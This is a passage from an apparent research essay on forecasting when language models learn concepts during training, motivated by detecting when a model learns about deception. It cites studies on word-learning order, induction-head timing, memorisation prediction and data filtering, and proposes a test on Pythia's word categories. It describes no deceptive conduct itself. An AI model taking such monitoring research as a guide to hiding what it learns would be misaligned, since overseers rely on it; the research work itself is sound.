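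No one appears to have tried this for deception, and the closest successes involve simpler targets. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the order in which language models learn words depends mainly on how common the words are. Howe cites an equation by Aoyama and Wilcox that predicts when induction forms from the batch size, the context length and how often pairs of tokens occur together. The equation predicts the same point in training for every seed, so Howe needed an internal signal to tell the runs apart.

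Forecasting specific content is much harder. Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model were better predictors than smaller, fully trained models, but still not good enough.

Measuring false alarms for deception would require models that never learn about it. Barez and colleagues describe similar work on biological hazards, in which O'Brien and others trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered text and could remove knowledge related to those hazards. Filtering out deception would be far harder because it appears throughout novels, news and history.

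A sensible first test would use concepts that are easier to label, such as the 35 word categories for which researchers have already identified when each forms in Pythia's training. One could calculate each category's strength from the text, publish predictions of when each will form, and then train a new model with frequent checkpoints between steps 128 and 2,000, the range in which the categories formed in Pythia.
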